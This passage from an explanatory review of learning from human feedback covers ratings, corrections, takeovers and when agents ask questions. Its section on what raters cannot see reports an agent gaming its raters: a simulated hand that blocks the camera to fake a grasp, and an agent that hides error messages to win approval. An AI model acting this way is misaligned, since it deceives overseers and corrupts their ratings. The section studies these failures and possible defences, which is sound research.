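During reinforcement learning, the agent practised against recordings of people giving instructions. Because recordings can't answer questions, this training gave the agent no way to learn that asking would help. Abramson and colleagues also worried that raters find short-term progress easiest to judge. If a task requires emptying a box before filling it, and raters usually mark emptying as a step backwards, the agent may avoid that necessary step.

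### Ratings from people playing alongside the agent

Raters watching recordings have time to think and nothing at stake. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) instead studied people who needed the agent's help. In their game, CerealBar, a human leader and an automated follower collect sets of matching cards in a 3D world. The leader types instructions and, while the follower carries them out, can press a positive or negative button at any time.

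Each press counts as +1 or −1. After allowing 0.2 seconds for reaction time, the system adds up the presses between one action and the next and keeps only the sign of the total as the reward. About 63% of actions got a reward this way. The researchers raised this to 82% by copying later rewards back to unrated actions, with about 7% of rewards wrong. Training makes actions with a reward of +1 more likely and those with −1 less likely, without considering later rewards. The updated follower then plays the next round.

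Over 11 rounds, 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions, the share of instructions the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Some of this gain may have come from players learning to give instructions the agent could handle, so Suhr and Artzi brought back the first version and randomly assigned players to it or the last one, without telling them which. The first version now scored 70.4% and the last 83.6%, so most of the improvement was in the agent. Suhr and Artzi attributed roughly a fifth of it to the players. The study cost about $16,000.

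A second experiment compared variations of the method over five rounds. Fourth-round accuracy was 76.8% when the researchers discarded all negative feedback and 81.0% when they kept it. An agent that began with about a quarter of the usual human demonstrations improved from 34.8% to 64.2%, but players gave positive ratings to only 2% of their first-round games with it. The agent learned about as much from feedback in its games with people as from the same number of games between two people, which cost much more to collect.

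Praise didn't fade in the longer study. The share of actions that drew a positive button press rose from 44.9% to 60.3%, and the share that drew a negative one fell from 10.1% to 4.7%. Perhaps the players mostly recorded whether each action was right because they had only two buttons and knew their presses would train the agent, whereas the dog trainers had a sliding scale and had just watched a baseline. How much ratings depend on the agent's recent behaviour probably varies with the task and the controls, so it is risky to design a product on the assumption that they do or don't depend on it without checking how its users rate.

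### Feedback in words

Feedback in words can explain things that a button press can't, but a training method still has to turn it into changes in behaviour. In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) did this with feedback from a language model rather than from people. They showed GPT-4 text descriptions of 20 steps of an agent's attempt and asked which steps had helped. A much smaller model, the language feedback model, learned to make the same judgements with less computation. The agent then attempted more tasks and trained on the steps that the small model approved.

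They tested this on ALFWorld, which consists of household tasks; ScienceWorld, a text simulation of basic science experiments; and Touchdown, in which an agent follows directions through street photographs. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in environments left out of the original training.

| What the agent imitated | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 62.6 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
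| Demonstrations and actions GPT-4 suggested | 56.0 | 39.0 | 58.0 |
| Demonstrations and its own approved steps | 64.1 | 47.1 | 59.7 |
| The same, after two further rounds in the test environments | 76.5 | 50.4 | 63.5 |

GPT-4 was more useful as a judge than as a source of actions to copy. An agent in ScienceWorld has many possible actions, and recognising a helpful one is easier than finding it. Most of the gain on ALFWorld came from practice in the new environments, where the small model judged the agent without further help from GPT-4.

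The agent in this study learned only from a yes or no for each step. Zhong and colleagues also trained a version that gives reasons for its yes or no, for example that the agent had found the candle it needed. The reasons let a person check the training data, but they give the agent no guidance on what to do differently.

*A Signal Contract for Online Language Grounding and Discovery in Decision-Making* (Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) uses more of what people say, in a simulated search-and-rescue task. A language model turns spoken reports into numbers and rules that another program can use while it works. A hazard report can rule out some actions, make others less likely or change the reward for approaching a place. The system extracted the right information from 91–100% of messy reports, including some in which speakers corrected themselves, compared with 20–36% for pattern-matching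 programs. Adding reports made the agent safer, but it gathered information faster only with a second component that suggested what to investigate next. The language model isn't trained during the task, so people are briefing the agent more than teaching it.

### What the rater can't see

All of these methods assume that the person can tell good behaviour from bad. OpenAI's account of the backflip also describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Some attempts happened to look like a grasp, raters preferred them, and training made them more common, so the robot didn't need to understand cameras or people.

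Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, modelled the general case, in which a rater sees observations instead of the full state and forms a belief about what happened. The Bradley-Terry formula still applies, but the real total *G* is replaced by the total the rater expects given what they saw. A system that assumes raters see everything will then learn to maximise how good its behaviour looks to them.

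In one of their examples, an agent installs software while the rater reads a log, and the agent can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts fail. An attempt with visible errors is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 on average, and one with hidden errors is worth 0. But the log is empty both after a hidden failure and when the agent doesn't try. A rater who thinks there is only a 10% chance that an empty log conceals a failure values it at −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7, so training favours it. A rater who put the chance at 90% would value an empty log at −5.4 and hiding errors at 0.3, so training would favour leaving errors visible.

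A rater's suspicion can also make the agent behave worse. In another example, the software installs silently when it succeeds, and a suspicious rater takes the silence to mean that the agent skipped the job. The agent learns to print a long log that the person would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means the agent gives up real value to stop the rater underestimating it. They call the first problem deceptive inflation, which means the agent gets better ratings by making the rater overestimate it more. They proved that when observations involve no randomness and the policy that looks best isn't actually the best, the agent must do at least one of the two.

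### Giving raters a better view

OpenAI fixed the problem with the robot hand by adding thick lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge, but someone first had to notice the problem. Lang and colleagues mention a more general version, in which people inspect a few attempts fully, which takes more effort, and judge the rest from a partial view.

Another possibility is to delay the rating. In *RLHS* (2025), a person or language model rates a chatbot's advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences. The rater no longer has to predict the outcome, so advice that merely sounds good should lose its advantage. In the kitchen, this would mean rating the robot after the microwave has run rather than when the door closes. However, the simulation has to be accurate. If it didn't include the fact that the white bowl is metal, it would wrongly show the lunch heating normally.

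Lang and colleagues adapted the learning method to account for the rater's limited view. With a model of what a rater would believe after each observation, the method can look for rewards that, combined with those beliefs, explain the ratings. In four small test cases with a simulated rater, the standard method never found the best policy and the adapted one found it in three. They attribute one of the three to luck, because the ratings didn't contain enough information to determine the best policy. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so no number of ratings based on that log can show how much the person minds the hiding.

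Where the ratings contain enough information, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the learned reward. But beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody keeps a complete picture of a complex environment in mind, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what raters expect about the features they care about. The learner may also be mistaken about the hidden state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses how an inaccurate model of the environment distorts an agent's beliefs and thereby the reward it learns from comparisons.

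A rater could also ask the agent what happened out of view. The agent that hid the error message had access to it, so a truthful answer would reveal the error. But if raters can't check the answers, training on their approval can reward a reassuring answer just as it rewarded an empty log. Lang and colleagues suggest drawing on the model's internal representations of the environment. This would require translating them into terms people understand, which they described in 2024 as an unsolved problem.

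## What do agents learn from corrections and takeovers?

When the kitchen robot reaches for the metal bowl, a person can press "bad", but they can also take the controls and guide the gripper to the plastic bowl, or say "the other one". A correction carries more information than a rating because it shows what the person would have done instead. Correcting is also harder than rating, because the person has to notice the mistake in time and know how to fix it.

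### Why copying isn't enough

The simplest way to teach a robot by example is to record a person doing the task through the robot's controls, then train a policy to predict the person's action from each camera image. This treats every moment as a separate prediction, but each action affects what the robot sees next. If the robot drifts a centimetre off the person's path, its camera shows a view that no demonstration contains. This makes its next action less reliable, so it may drift further.

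*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how fast a copying policy's errors can add up. If the policy departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert reaches, and each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1, then its total loss over *T* steps can exceed the expert's by up to *T*²ε.

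Suppose the robot carries a bowl across the kitchen in 100 steps, with a chance ε = 0.001 of making an error at each step. If the demonstrations never show how to get back on course, one error puts the robot off course for the rest of the trip. The chance that it has gone wrong by step *t* is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, which adds up to an average of about 4.9 steps off course over the trip. For a trip of 200 steps, the average is about 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of steps off course.

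Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the missing examples. After training on the demonstrations, the robot acts by itself, and the expert labels each situation the robot reaches with the action they would have taken. The researchers add these labelled situations to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and repeat. The extra cost is then at most roughly *uT*ε, where ε is the error rate in situations the robot reaches and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on.

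If a person could get the bowl back on course within three steps, *u* is 3. The policy then loses 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3 steps on the short trip and 0.6 on the long one. A policy that has to handle more situations may make more errors, but even at ten times the error rate it would lose 3 steps on the short trip, still fewer than 4.9.

The argument assumes that mistakes are recoverable. If the robot drops and breaks the bowl, no expert can undo it, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage over copying disappears. Some policy of the type being trained must also be able to match the expert in all these situations, or ε stays high. Finally, the learning method must be "no-regret", meaning that over many rounds its average performance approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Ross and colleagues derive this property from a mathematical condition on the training objective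 that large neural networks generally don't meet. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, also cautions that the bounds don't guarantee good performance from a limited amount of data.

DAgger worked in the paper's experiments. In a racing game, a policy that copied a human player didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were much alike and rarely showed the player recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Policies that copied it often got stuck right against obstacles, where the program had never been.

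### Who decides when to take over

DAgger requires people to steer a machine that isn't following their steering, which is unnatural. In one version the person's actions have no effect, and in another, control switches at random between the person and the policy. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that people experience the switching as a lag in the controls and change how they steer, which makes their labels worse.

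In HG-DAgger, the policy acts until the person sees trouble. The person then takes full control and hands it back once the situation is safe. Only the actions recorded during takeovers go into the training data. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car weaving between stationary cars on a two-lane road, starting with 10,000 recorded actions and adding about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the policy gained more control. They also trained and tested the methods on a real car with simulated obstacles.

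The method's drawback is that someone has to watch the whole time. Kelly and colleagues accept that it is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise danger and react, and one person can hardly watch a warehouse full of robots this way.

The robot can instead request a takeover. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) bases the request on two estimates. It estimates novelty by training several versions of the policy on different samples of the data and measuring how much their actions differ. It estimates risk as the chance that the robot will fail to complete the task from where it is. The risk estimate is needed because even a familiar situation can be delicate, such as moving a fork close to someone's mouth. The person sets a budget, for example requests in 1% of steps, and the system sets each threshold at the level that 1% of past situations exceeded. It hands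 control back only when risk is lower than the level that triggers a request, so that control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

They measure the burden on the person as

*B* = *C* × (*L* + *I*)

where *C* is the number of takeovers, *L* is the time lost in switching and *I* is the average number of actions the person takes in each. If switching costs 10 steps, five takeovers of 20 actions have a burden of 5 × 30 = 150, while two takeovers of 50 actions have a burden of 2 × 60 = 120. The person performs 100 actions either way, but fewer interruptions make the work lighter. The formula doesn't count time spent watching, so it understates the burden of methods like HG-DAgger.

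In a study of ThriftyDAgger, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while also doing a concentration task. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the people's performance by 58% and the robots' by 80%. But a robot that decides when to ask for help gets none with mistakes it doesn't foresee. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies the timing of requests as a key influence on how useful the resulting corrections are for training VLAs. Sometimes a robot could ask a question instead of requesting a takeover, but choosing between them requires well-calibrated confidence.

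### Corrections in words

Taking over a robot arm requires equipment and practice, whereas almost anyone can say "move a bit to the left". *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learns from such remarks. Every four seconds, a high-level policy uses recent camera images to choose a short instruction, such as "pick up the sponge". A low-level policy turns the instruction into movements of two robot arms.

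When something goes wrong, a person watching says "stop" and then gives a correction, which temporarily replaces the high-level policy's instruction so that the robot responds at once. The system also stores the correction with the camera images, including those from the two seconds before the person spoke, since people take time to react. Later, the researchers retrain the high-level policy on the original data plus the stored corrections, and it can then issue the correction itself in a similar situation. The low-level policy doesn't change, so the robot learns when to use its existing movements but doesn't learn new ones.

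Shi and colleagues tested the system on packing a bag, preparing trail mix and cleaning a plate, with 20 trials per condition. Live spoken corrections raised success rates at the stages of these tasks by 15 to 50 percentage points. After retraining, the rates were still 15 to 45 points above the original without spoken corrections. The retrained high-level policy also issued corrective instructions, which it had rarely done before, such as to open the gripper wider before another attempt or to wiggle an object that had caught on the bag. The people giving corrections had no background in robotics or computer science, but they had also recorded the demonstrations, so they knew the robot better than a new owner would.

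Corrections work only if the low-level policy can follow them. The researchers had to record many small adjustments in advance, along with the operators' recoveries from their own mistakes. They removed the moments leading up to each mistake so that the robot wouldn't learn to make it. Even with a person correcting it live, the robot was far from perfect and did only a little better than the retrained version did without help. Most further progress would therefore have to come from better low-level skills.

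VLAs still have this difficulty. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) note in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* that instructions with nearly the same meaning can produce very different behaviour, and that no wording will make a robot pour if it has only learned to pick things up and put them down. Their system tries many rewordings on the robot and trains a language model to produce the kind that worked. It uses the person's original instruction unless it predicts that rewording will help. In environments used for training, this improved performance by 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on a real arm. So a sensible correction may fail because of its wording, and the person can't easily tell that the wording was the problem.

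### Adding practice to corrections

A policy that only copies corrections cannot become faster or more precise than the people giving them. A policy trained with reinforcement learning can, but on a real robot it may take impractically long to succeed even once. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) combined corrections with reinforcement learning in a system called HIL-SERL, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*.

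A person first records 20 to 30 demonstrations, plus about five minutes of successes and failures to train a program that recognises when the task is done. The robot then practises, earning a reward only for success, while the person watches and takes over with a handheld 3D mouse when it gets stuck. The system stores the demonstrations and the robot's practice separately, and adds the takeovers to both stores. Training draws equally from the two, which gives the person's actions extra weight, but the robot can still abandon them if it finds actions that earn more reward.

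HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials of every task. The table compares it with HG-DAgger, which had the same number of practice episodes and about as many takeovers. Training time includes resets and computation.

| Task | Training time (hours) | HG-DAgger success (%) | Seconds per attempt, HG-DAgger / HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29 | 8.3 / 4.8 |
| Fitting a car dashboard part | 2 | 41 | 20.3 / 8.8 |
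| Passing an object between arms | 2.5 | 79 | 16.1 / 13.6 |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2 | 9.1 / 7.2 |

A person had to supervise throughout these hours, although takeovers became shorter and rarer and eventually stopped. The takeovers were essential for the harder tasks. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with more demonstrations, for a total of 200, the success rate fell to 48% on the memory card task and 0% on the dashboard task. Without demonstrations or takeovers, the robot never succeeded at either task.

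Luo and colleagues advise people against repeatedly taking over from the robot for long stretches and finishing the task, especially early in training. This leads the system to overestimate how promising the robot's situation was before the takeover, because the person produced the success. Short, specific corrections worked better.

HIL-SERL trains a small separate policy for each task. The company Physical Intelligence applied a similar combination to a large VLA already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. In its method, RECAP (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π∗0.6*), the robot attempts a task many times, people label each attempt a success or failure, and an operator sometimes takes over. A second model learns to estimate how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. Comparing its estimates over time gives each action's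 advantage, the same quantity that COACH assumes people express in their ratings.

Suppose the model estimates that 400 steps remain, and 50 steps later it estimates 320. The robot got 80 steps closer to finishing in only 50 steps, so the advantage is +30. If the second estimate were 380, the advantage would be −30. The VLA then trains on all the data, with each action marked "positive" or "negative" depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold. When the robot is working, the VLA always gets the "positive" mark, which prompts it to choose actions like those marked positive in training. RECAP marks every human correction positive, which assumes that people always correct well.

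Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. Compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations of the task, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and on a varied set of laundry, and roughly halved the failures. Success rates exceeded 90% on everything except the varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and it folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

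Human input is reported in attempts rather than hours. Operators intervened in 429 attempts at espresso, 287 at varied laundry, and 720 at boxes over two rounds. If every attempt had lasted the full time limit used in testing, they would add up to about 24, 40 and 120 hours respectively, with the operator in control for only part of that time. These totals exclude the original demonstrations, labelling and resetting the scene.

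It isn't clear how much of the gain came from takeovers, because the espresso, varied laundry and box tasks used both takeovers and unassisted practice. On a simpler task, folding T-shirts and shorts, successes per hour rose by 50% without takeovers. The robot was already nearly as fast as the operator on that task, which made useful corrections hard to give. Amin and colleagues conclude that takeovers mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself, while practice improves speed and detail. They point out that this differs from the theory behind DAgger, in which an expert's labels are enough. Real operators interrupt the robot when they take over, and their corrections vary in quality.

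Researchers have since tried to learn more from each takeover. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses the actions people choose when they intervene to shape the robot's estimates of future reward. It compares this method with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five real tasks, each starting from 20 demonstrations. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises earlier systems of this kind for applying reinforcement learning to the whole task instead of separating its stages, and for not explicitly handling changes in what the robot sees.

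### What a demonstration leaves open

Even a perfect demonstration may not show why the person acted as they did. Suppose someone guides a robot arm carrying coffee around a laptop and close to a person. They may want to protect the laptop, bring the coffee within that person's reach, or both. A robot that copies the curve will do well until somebody moves the laptop. Takeovers have the same problem, since pulling the arm to the left doesn't show why its previous path was wrong.

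One response is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward behind the movement. A common model assumes that people choose a path τ with probability proportional to exp(*R*(τ)), where *R* is the total reward they attach to it. But if the goals of protecting the laptop and approaching the person give the same rewards to the available paths, the demonstration is equally probable under both. A second demonstration with the laptop elsewhere could distinguish the two goals, but people don't want to give dozens of demonstrations for one chore.

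*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language to narrow down what a demonstration could mean. If the person says only "stay away", the instruction is ambiguous too. A language model then compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one and, because the person made a detour around the laptop, rewrites the instruction as "stay away from the laptop". *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* (Shipps, 2026) gives the example of a robot putting coffee on a desk without disturbing a video call, a task where people are unlikely to spell out everything the robot should avoid.

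A language model then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for the clarified instruction, such as the positions of the gripper and the laptop. During training, the system randomly changes the other numbers and penalises the reward model if its output changes. The reward model therefore learns to ignore the person's position when only the laptop matters. The simpler method of deleting the unmarked numbers worked poorly when the language model marked the wrong ones, because the reward model could not recover the deleted information.

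In simulation, this approach needed on average 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a method that gave the instruction directly to the reward model. On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, the gap between the paths it selected and the best available paths was 44.8% smaller than with the other method. However, every scene involved the same few things: a mug, a table, a laptop and a person.

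The clarifications were also right only 76.4% of the time, in a test where each vague instruction concerned just one object. When several interpretations fit the demonstration, the language model lists them all and the system trains on each, without asking the person which one they meant.

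## How does an agent decide whether to ask?

An agent can often clear up a vague instruction in seconds by asking the person what they meant. But each question interrupts the person, and answering one for every bowl and cup could take them as much effort as doing the job themselves. Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on how likely the agent's guess is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

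### What an answer is worth

Suppose the kitchen robot's best guess about the bowl is right with probability *p*. A mistake costs *L*, and asking costs *c*, which covers the delay and the interruption. If the robot acts at once, it loses (1 − *p*)*L* on average. If it asks and the person always answers correctly, it loses only *c*. So it should ask when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

With *p* = 0.7, *L* = 10 and *c* = 2, the average loss is 3 if the robot acts and 2 if it asks, so it should ask.

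People sometimes mishear a question or answer without looking. If the answer is right with probability *r* and the robot follows it, asking costs *c* + (1 − *r*)*L* on average. It is then better than acting when

(*r* − *p*)*L* > *c*

With perfect answers, *r* = 1 and the left side is 3, as before. With *r* = 0.85 it is 1.5, which is less than the cost of asking, so the robot should go with its own guess. In this example, the person has to be right more than 90% of the time for asking to be worthwhile. At 70% or below, asking wouldn't help even if it cost nothing, because the robot's guess is at least as good as the person's answer.

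Many systems use a simpler rule and ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. With perfect answers, the first condition above becomes *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*, so the right level depends on the stakes. If the penalty is 2 for asking and 10 for a mistake, the robot should ask when it is less than 80% confident. If the penalty for a mistake rises to 100, the robot should ask below 98%, and if that penalty falls to 1, the robot should never ask.

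Some mistakes are also worse than others. Suppose a robot is making a salad and there is a 2% chance that tonight's guest is allergic to nuts. Adding nuts for an allergic guest counts as a loss of 1,000, and leaving them out for anyone else counts as a loss of 1, because the salad is duller. The expected loss is 20 if the robot adds nuts and 0.98 if it leaves them out. A robot that acts whenever it is 95% confident would add them, since it is 98% confident that the guest has no allergy, but one that minimizes expected loss would leave them out. A perfectly reliable answer from the host would then reduce the expected loss by only 0.98, so the robot shouldn't phone the host if the call counts as a loss of 2, but it should ask if the host is standing next to it and a question counts as a loss of 0.5.

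The general quantity is the value of information, which is the expected improvement in outcome from learning something before acting, compared with acting now:

VoI(*q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) *V*(after answer *y*) − *V*(now)

*V* is the expected value of the best available action, and the sum runs over the possible answers *y* to question *q*. The agent should ask the question with the highest VoI(*q*) − *c* if that value is above zero, and otherwise act. The same calculation applies to looking in a cupboard or lifting a bowl, where *c* is the time this takes.

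An answer has no value unless it could change what the agent does. If the soup and the stew are both in plastic bowls and the person wants everything heated, asking which they prefer would teach the robot their preference but wouldn't improve the result. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) make this objection to methods that choose whichever question reduces uncertainty most.

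### Asking, acting or doing nothing

Decision theorists developed the concept of the value of information in the 1960s, and by 1999 software designers were applying similar reasoning to assistants. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

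Suppose doing what the user wants is worth 1, doing the opposite is worth 0, and asking is worth 0.8 in either case, because it gets the right result but annoys the user a little. If the probability that the user wants an appointment is *p*, acting is worth *p* and doing nothing is worth 1 − *p*. LookOut should then do nothing when *p* is below 20%, ask between 20% and 80%, and act above 80%. If the user is busy and a question is worth only 0.6, LookOut should ask only when *p* is between 40% and 60%. If a question is worth less than 0.5, asking is never the best choice.

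In Horvitz's full version, each combination of what the program does and what the user wants has its own value, and these values change with circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar window is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should be more confident before opening one. Horvitz also found that people spent longer on long messages before they were ready for help, and he built this delay into the program. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites later research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do their task, so *c* can change from one minute to the next.

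### Estimating the value with a language model

LookOut had only one goal, but a person talking to a robot or a language-model agent could want almost anything. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate the probabilities in the formula. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, it predicts how likely each answer is and re-estimates the probabilities as if it had received that answer. The system then calculates how much better its best action would be, on average, than if it acted without asking, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive, and repeats the calculation after each real answer.

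The researchers tested this method on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease from a patient's conversation with a doctor, recommending flights, and shopping from vague requests. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives for each task and cost. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, and in one example the method kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a fixed confidence threshold would have stopped it.

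The rule did worse when the penalty for each question was higher. On the combined animal and medical task, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule shouldn't do worse on average than never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

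The formula as they use it also assumes that the first action is final. In the kitchen, a person who is watching may say "the other one" as soon as the robot reaches for the wrong bowl. If that lowers the penalty for a mistake from 10 to 3, the average penalty for acting at once is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, and the robot should reach for the plastic bowl without asking. This works only if the person can see the mistake in time and undo it.

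REVOIR, a method from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, includes such corrections in the calculation. It keeps a short list of guesses about what the user wants, in ordinary language, and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates both the answer to a question and the correction that might follow an action. In a test on ambiguous factual questions, the researchers compared users who could correct an answer with users who couldn't. When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked fewer clarifying questions and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more.

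REVOIR was also tested on cooking tasks in a text simulation of a household, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences about milk or the order of serving. With examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as a system that always asked, but it asked an eleventh as many questions. So REVOIR's calculation mainly reduced the number of questions, and the examples accounted for most of the improvement in preferences satisfied. Simulated users gave all the answers. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that becomes useful only after a second one.

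### Setting a threshold from past mistakes

All these calculations need a good estimate of *p*, so the system must be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. If a model reports 95% confidence in guesses that are right 70% of the time, it will estimate the expected loss from acting at 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 when it is really 0.3 × 10 = 3, and it won't ask.

KnowNo, the system Ren and colleagues built for the robot with the two bowls, works even if the language model's confidence is inaccurate. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits Vovk and collaborators with developing the method over several decades.

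KnowNo gives the language model the instruction and a text description of the scene, and the model proposes four next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "option not listed here", shuffles the five, labels them A to E, and asks the model to answer with one letter. It uses the probability the model gives each letter as the confidence score for that option. Longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities whatever they mean, and scoring letters instead of whole sentences avoids this problem. In one set of simulated tasks, where instructions left the number of objects vague, the robot asked every time with sentence scoring and 79% of the time with letter scoring.

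The next step is calibration. The engineers collect scenarios like those the robot will meet, mark the right option in each, and record how much confidence the model gave it. The error score is 1 minus this confidence, so a high score means that the model thought the right option unlikely. With *N* scenarios and a permitted error rate ε, the threshold is the *k*th smallest error score, where

*k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

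and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose there are nine scenarios with these results, in order of error score:

| Scenario | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the right option | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Error score | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

For an error rate of 20%, *k* = 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth smallest error score is 0.70, so in a new scenario KnowNo forms the prediction set from every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

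Now the person says "place the bowl in the microwave". If the model gives 0.60 to the plastic bowl, 0.34 to the metal one and 0.06 to the other three options together, the prediction set contains both bowls, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the model gives 0.85 to the plastic bowl and 0.12 to the metal one, the set contains only the plastic bowl, so the robot picks it up without asking.

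The method works because, if the new scenario comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its error score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions among them. In eight of those positions it is no higher than the eighth smallest old score, so the right option is in the set at least 80% of the time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the technique makes no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how the model arrived at its confidence. A worse model produces larger sets and more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the planner still met its 85% target but needed help in 86% of scenarios instead of 67%.

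The 80% is an average over possible calibration sets. With a set of nine, there is about a 7% chance that the true rate is below 60%. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios, which took them between one and a half and four hours to label. They also made the threshold slightly stricter, so that the target would hold for 99% of calibration sets.

The guaranteed rate is also an average over situations, so the mistakes can be concentrated in one kind of request. The *Gentle Introduction* describes proofs that, without further assumptions, no method of this kind can guarantee the rate for each situation separately. In one KnowNo trial, a person asked the robot to put a soda in the drawer without saying which drawer. The prediction set contained only the top drawer, because the language model is biased towards top drawers over middle ones. The person did mean the top drawer, but if they had wanted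 the middle one, the robot would have used the wrong drawer without asking.

KnowNo's threshold also doesn't account for how harmful a mistake would be. If two harmless apples had the same scores as the bowls in the example, 0.60 and 0.34, the robot would ask about them too. An engineer can choose a lower error rate for dangerous tasks, but then the robot asks more about everything in those tasks. The value-of-information rule does account for harm, but it needs reliable probabilities, whereas conformal prediction can use poor confidence scores.

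### Tasks with several steps

A guarantee for one step doesn't carry over to a whole task. If a robot had an independent 95% chance of getting each of five steps right, it would get all five right only about 77% of the time. In practice the steps aren't independent, because each action affects what the robot sees next, so the argument about ranks doesn't apply to individual steps.

KnowNo treats each complete task as one item in the calibration set. The task's score is the lowest confidence the model gave to the right option at any step, so a task with scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.35 counts as 0.35. The engineers calculate a threshold from these lowest scores, and the robot applies it at every step of a new task. If the new task's lowest score passes the threshold, all its other scores do too, so the right option is in every prediction set. The robot takes that option if it is the only one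 in the set, and otherwise asks a person which option is right. But a longer task has more chances of a low score, which lowers the threshold and makes the robot ask more often.

Ren and colleagues tested this on a robot arm sorting toy food onto two plates by a person's preferences. There were 28 foods, but the language model was told only ten preferences and had to infer the rest or ask. Over 50 trials with a target success rate of 75%, the robot completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It needed help in 92% of trials and at 58% of steps.

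[Correction: in the preceding paragraph, read "the researchers told the language model about only ten preferences, so it had to infer the rest or ask".]

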